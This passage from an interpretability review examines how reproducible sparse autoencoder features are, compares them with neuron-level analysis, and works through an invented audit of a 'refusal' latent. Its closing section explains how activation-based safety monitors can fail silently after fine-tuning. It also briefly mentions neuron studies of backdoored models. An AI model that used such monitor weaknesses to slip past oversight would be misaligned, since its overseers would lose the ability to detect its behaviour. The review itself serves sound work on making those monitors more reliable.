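A different sparsity rule can remove the late-layer advantage without any correction. In another comparison at block 12 of Pythia-1.4B, the sharing rate for the top 50 was 10% with TopK, 14% with BatchTopK and 12% with JumpReLU, but 98.5% with ReLU and an L1 penalty, slightly higher than TopK's 96% at the final block. A researcher who used only TopK could mistake its weakness in the middle layers for a fact about how the model stores features.

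The dominant direction probably does not explain the whole-dictionary trend in GPT-2. At layer 4, 21.9% of the 16,384 latents are unstable, or nearly 3,600. Delisle and Tan found a median of about 65 latents sharing the dominant direction in GPT-2's middle layer, and doubling the width barely changed that number. Unless such latents are far more common at layer 4, most of the instability there must have another cause.

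#### Molecular and vision transformers

A transformer trained on molecules is a counter-example, because its early-layer dictionaries were more reproducible than its later ones. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) trained ReLU SAEs on a six-layer model that generates molecules as text strings, and compared dictionaries of different widths at the same layer. At layer 1, more than 80% of the features in a smaller dictionary had a match in a larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with only 55–65% at layers 3 to 5.

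The strict threshold probably exaggerates the difference. The average best cosine was 0.94 at layer 1 for the two wider dictionaries and still about 0.90 in the deeper layers, so many of the deeper features that failed to meet the threshold must have come close. Poor reconstruction can't fully explain the decline, because the SAEs reconstructed the last layer more easily than the middle ones. Varadi and colleagues suggest that features in deep layers may split more as the dictionary grows. Their result shows that late dictionaries need not be more stable, but their model is small and its text follows a rigid chemical grammar, so language models may not follow the same pattern.

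The evidence from vision models is harder to interpret. In Li's study of DINOv2, matched features had similar effects far more often at layer 11 than at layer 6, but the dictionary at layer 11 was also half as wide.

Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 96.2% of the variance in image-patch activations at block 8 of DINOv2. In versions of the model with registers, which are extra tokens where it can store intermediate results, that direction accounted for only about 4%. A layer's depth alone therefore doesn't determine whether one direction dominates. The experiments measured reconstruction, not agreement between seeds, so they don't show whether registers would also change how reproducibility varies across layers.

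Reproducibility rises with depth in GPT-2 at both widths, but this does not show that late-layer features are more reliable in general. For the most important features of a TopK dictionary, researchers should first remove the dominant direction and check whether the late-layer advantage remains.

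## Can a sparse feature be treated as a stable unit?

Researchers who accept the same experimental results still disagree about what an SAE feature is. Some treat a dictionary as one useful description among many, while others expect better dictionaries to converge on real parts of the model. Since October 2026, several have also argued for returning to the model's own neurons, which can be studied without a dictionary. Which view is right affects what researchers can claim about a single feature.

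### One description among many

Paulo and Belrose take the low overlap between seeds as a sign that an SAE gives a pragmatic decomposition of the activations rather than a universal list of the model's features. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well with different latents, just as a navigator can give a ship's position by latitude and longitude or by distance and bearing from a lighthouse.

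A navigator can convert exactly between those two systems, but no exact conversion exists between two SAEs that leave different errors. A result about one latent may therefore be an artifact of the particular dictionary. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, suggest treating such results as statistical estimates. The title refers to a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Some regions seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

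Searching a dictionary carries the same risk. If none of 16,384 latents were related to refusal, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 820 of them. Requiring a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, would keep the chance of one or more false positives under 5%. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty. By that standard, researchers can use a dictionary that isn't unique if the uncertainty they report accounts for the choice of dictionary.

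### Consistency as a requirement

Song and colleagues argue that SAE developers should report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Other projects reuse public SAEs and their labels, and researchers target particular latents to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Both uses assume that the latents don't depend much on the seed.

Theory offers some hope that this is achievable. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about exact sparse descriptions, in which a suitable set of

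$$k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

examples is enough to fix a dictionary with $F$ latents, $k$ of them active at a time, up to order and scale. For 16 latents with three active, that is 940,800 examples. For 16,384 latents with 20 active, it is about $10^{133}$, far more than any dataset could contain.

Song and colleagues trained SAEs on 50,000 artificial examples made from 16 known features. TopK SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But these dictionaries had exactly as many latents as there were features. With 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity to the true features fell to 0.75, and the PW-MCC between runs was 0.60. If language models have more features than their dictionaries have latents, the second case is more realistic. The results on artificial data also don't establish which recipe is best, since ReLU dictionaries were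 much more repeatable than TopK ones in GPT-2.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent dictionary doesn't necessarily describe the model faithfully. A recipe that always returned the same arbitrary directions would be perfectly consistent. They also accept that a one-off project may have better uses for its compute than a second training run, but think researchers should then list the missing consistency check as a limitation.

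### Real atoms

Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features gives a reason to expect a single correct dictionary. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a list of $M$ atoms, and that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary of the same size and sparsity can describe all the activations exactly. A well-behaved dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents would need at least $2K$ of them for some activation.

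They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person also needs a word for "no sidewalk". That vocabulary is as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing the lone tree now takes two words instead of one. This creates pressure to use the separate concepts.

Peng and colleagues note that the theorem's conclusion is so strong that one might take it as evidence against the assumptions. Real SAEs leave part of the variance unexplained, and real concepts don't occur in every combination. The theorem also doesn't exclude other dictionaries with more than $M$ latents that use $K$ or more at a time. In the experiments, most features of a narrow dictionary reappeared in wider ones, which supports the theory, but agreement between seeds fell sharply as the dictionaries grew.

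Even recovering the atoms might not be enough, because the features a model uses need not add up to its activations. Suppose an activation is $t\,a + u\,b$, where $t$ is temperature, $u$ is humidity, and $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular directions. A later layer could use $t+u$ as a measure of discomfort. The model would then use three features, but an SAE could reconstruct the activation perfectly with two latents and have none for discomfort.

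### Groups of latents

If individual latents change while the space they span stays the same, it may be better to make claims about the space than about the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different seeds occupy a similar region. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span such a subspace. Removing the subspace from an activation $h$ gives $h - UU^{\top}h$. Rotating the axes within the subspace leaves $UU^{\top}$ unchanged, so the result of the intervention doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

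For example, one dictionary might have directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another might have directions at 45 and 135 degrees in the same plane. Removing the whole plane from the activation $(1, 0)$ leaves zero. Removing only the direction at 0 degrees also leaves zero, but removing only the one at 45 degrees leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$.

The region that Gerasimov and colleagues found covers more than half of GPT-2's dimensions, which is too large to represent a concept. Choosing a smaller group of features would require a selection rule, and that rule may depend on the dictionary. Many stable features also reappear individually, so replacing them with a group would discard useful detail.

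### A source of hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, avoid much of this dispute by recommending SAEs for discovering concepts that a researcher couldn't have named in advance. They review two large evaluations in which the researchers chose the concepts first and SAEs lost to simpler methods. In one, which used 113 classification tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers using SAE latents did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, prompting and fine-tuning both steered models better than SAEs did.

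SAEs have done better when the goal is to identify a concept, for example when researchers want to know which properties of a headline attract clicks. If a latent seems to represent surprise, people can label new headlines for surprise and check whether the surprising ones get more clicks. If they do, the finding holds even if the latent never reappears.

This doesn't help with concepts that the search misses. If a relevant latent has a 50% chance of appearing in each dictionary, five independent dictionaries all lack it only 3% of the time. If the chance is 5%, all five lack it 77% of the time. Searching several dictionaries therefore helps, but finding no latent for a concept such as deception is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

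### The return to neurons

Studying neurons removes the dictionary altogether. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B can explain subject-verb agreement, such as the choice of "are" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. Let $m$ be the average amount by which the right verb form outscores the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

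$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. About 200 neurons came close to this, and removing them almost eliminated the preference for the right form. SAE circuits were no smaller for the same faithfulness.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, where a matrix has mixed the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap. The sentences came from four simple templates, so less regular behaviour may need larger circuits.

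*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. The audits treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata thinks many neurons look polysemantic because they come to detect related patterns as they learn. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

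In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of what the neurons do. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although telling them from closely related passages would be a harder test. When a neuron was strongly active, activity simulated from its description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

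In a LessWrong reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how sparse the neurons are, measuring how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the Goodfire model, the rule of keeping the strongest 7.8% did not apply to a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. These larger counts cover everything the model needs to predict a token, so they are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits, which explain one grammatical choice.

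*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel, so it has the same effect on seemingly unrelated inputs. In the study's samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

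### What a neuron's number still depends on

A neuron has no dictionary seed, width or L0, but its number still depends on the model. The order of an MLP's neurons doesn't affect what it computes, just as the order of an SAE's latents doesn't, so neuron 2760 in one pretrained model has no special relation to neuron 2760 in one trained from different random weights.

Fine-tuning normally keeps neurons in the same order because it starts from the existing weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used this to compare fine-tuned models with their base versions, neuron by neuron. They examined models with backdoors and other trained-in misbehaviour and concluded that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. This agrees with the evidence for feature drift in SAEs. But the same neuron can receive different inputs after fine-tuning,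 so its old description may no longer fit.

The results of neuron studies also depend on researchers' choices. The attribution method affects which neurons are included in a circuit, and the threshold for weak activations affects how many functions a neuron seems to have. Studying neurons makes checkpoints easier to compare because there are no dictionaries to match, but researchers still have to test what each neuron does at each checkpoint.

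### Matching claims to evidence

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce. The test needed for an SAE feature depends on the claim made about it.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A numbered latent | "Latent 8127 of dictionary A responds to harmful requests" | New text, with the same dictionary and checkpoint |
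| A direction | "Dictionaries for this layer reliably contain this direction" | Dictionaries retrained with other seeds |
| A concept | "The model recognises harmful requests and uses this to refuse" | Similar activity across dictionaries, and a causal test |
| A layer profile | "These features are mostly in late layers" | Every layer, with other widths and checkpoints |

The causal test matters because features that look alike can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. They have similar examples and both promote words for green. Suppressing the second changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the first doesn't change it. The first seems to handle colour codes, since suppressing it when the question asks for the hexadecimal code for green changes the answer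 to the code for blue. A feature can therefore matter even if suppressing it has no effect on one question.

Anthropic assembled ten groups of such lookalikes, each with one feature that changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the right feature's rank averaged 0.457 when Claude saw only the texts that activate each feature most strongly. The average improved to 0.381 when Claude also saw which later features each one influences. The groups were deliberately difficult, but the results show that a label based on examples can tell us little about a feature's effect.

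### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor trains a TopK dictionary with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of a chat model. Latent 8127 seems to be about refusal. The auditor tests it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests that were not among the examples that suggested this interpretation. The latent is active on 82% of the harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones. Ablating it lowers refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 65%, while ablating random latents with similar activity has almost no effect.

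The label "refusal" is still premature. If the latent is inactive when the model declines a harmless request, for instance because it can't look up today's share prices, "harmful request" would be a better label.

The auditor then retrains the dictionary with five new seeds and, before looking at the results, sets two criteria for matching latent 8127. A latent matches in direction if its cosine similarity with latent 8127 is at least 0.7. It matches in behaviour if the requests that activate it have a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.7 with those that activate latent 8127, and ablating it lowers refusals by at least 20 points. The table shows the nearest latent for each seed.

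| Seed | Decoder cosine | Overlap in activity | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 90% |

Four of the five dictionaries contain the direction, and three have a latent with the same behaviour. Five seeds are too few to call the direction stable. With four matches in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the probability that the direction reappears is 28% to 99%. Even if every run produced a match, it would take 59 runs to be 95% confident that this probability is above 95%.

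In seeds 4 and 5, several latents may share the same role. Using a separate set of requests, the auditor adds latents to a group until the group covers 80% of the harmful requests. This takes two latents for seed 4 and three for seed 5. Ablating these groups lowers refusals on the test requests to 66% and 68%. Ablating random groups of the same size never lowers refusals below 93%, so the number of latents ablated doesn't explain the effect.

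Next, the auditor trains five dictionaries with 65,536 latents, keeping L0 and the number of training tokens the same. Four again have a direction with a cosine above 0.7, so a study that compared only directions would find no effect of width. But the nearest latents now respond only to narrower categories, such as requests about weapons. Their overlap with latent 8127 is at most 0.4, and ablating any one of them leaves refusals above 83%. Ablating groups of four to six latents lowers refusals to between 63% and 69% in all five dictionaries.

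Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations. The tuned model still refuses 94% of the harmful requests, and the frozen original dictionary explains almost as much variance as before. But latent 8127 is now active on only 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. Ablating the latent lowers the refusal rate only to 85%.

The direction itself still affects refusals after fine-tuning. Removing the whole component of the activations along it lowers refusals to 62%, compared with 60% before fine-tuning. The auditor also trains five new dictionaries on the fine-tuned model. Two have a single latent with the original behaviour, compared with three before, but this difference is too small to be meaningful with five seeds. All five have a small group of latents that together behave the same way.

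| Evidence | Wording that it permits |
|---|---|
| Original dictionary | "In dictionary A, latent 8127 is active on 82% of new harmful requests, and ablating it lowers refusals from 95% to 65%." |
| Five new seeds | "Four of five retrained dictionaries contain a similar direction, and three have a single latent with similar activity and effect." |
| Two widths | "At both widths, small groups of latents respond to harmful requests and support refusal. At the larger width, no single latent does the whole job." |
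| Fine-tuned checkpoint | "After fine-tuning, latent 8127 misses about half of harmful requests, but removing its direction still reduces refusals." |

None of these results justifies calling latent 8127 "the refusal feature". They also don't show whether refusal features are concentrated in late layers, because the auditor studied only one layer.

### Steering, circuits and monitors after an update

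Steering can tolerate the most change. In the invented audit, someone who had saved the direction could keep using it after fine-tuning, even though latent 8127 had become unreliable. The right steering strength and the side effects may still have changed, so both need testing on the new checkpoint. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of suitable neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Steering with these vectors doesn't require a dictionary, but it still requires the same tests.

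A circuit diagram is more fragile because it depends on many features at once. If 20 latents each had an independent 75% chance of reappearing in a new dictionary, all 20 would reappear only 0.3% of the time. Even at 95% each, the chance would be 36%. Failing to reproduce the same diagram is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation has changed. Where single latents are unstable, it would be better to use groups of them as nodes, and to check whether the circuit still has high faithfulness at the new checkpoint. Neuron circuits don't depend on latents reappearing in a new dictionary, but they need the same faithfulness check.

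A monitor built on a latent can fail after fine-tuning without anyone noticing. Suppose latent 8127 monitors 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Before fine-tuning, it raises 82 correct alarms and 396 false ones. Afterwards, it raises 48 correct alarms and 297 false ones. The total falls from 478 to 345, which someone could easily mistake for a drop in harmful requests. The monitor now misses 52 harmful requests a day instead of 18, but its operators would discover this only by rerunning it on a labelled set of requests after every update.

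This problem is becoming more pressing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to near-term safety work, including monitors that read a model's internal activations. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

A shared dictionary could make such monitors easier to update. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four language models with about 1 billion parameters each, giving every model its own encoder and decoder. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Adding a new or further-trained model requires training only that model's encoder, decoder and biases, so the latents keep their numbers and labels. But training explicitly rewards agreement between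 models, so a shared latent number doesn't prove that a monitor still works. The new encoder needs the same labelled test, and the dictionary may have no latent for a behaviour that the new model has just learned.

A monitor can use a classifier trained on labelled examples instead of SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap found that suitable neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than such classifiers. Anyone who already has labelled requests for checking a monitor can use some of them to train a classifier on the new checkpoint and keep the rest for testing.
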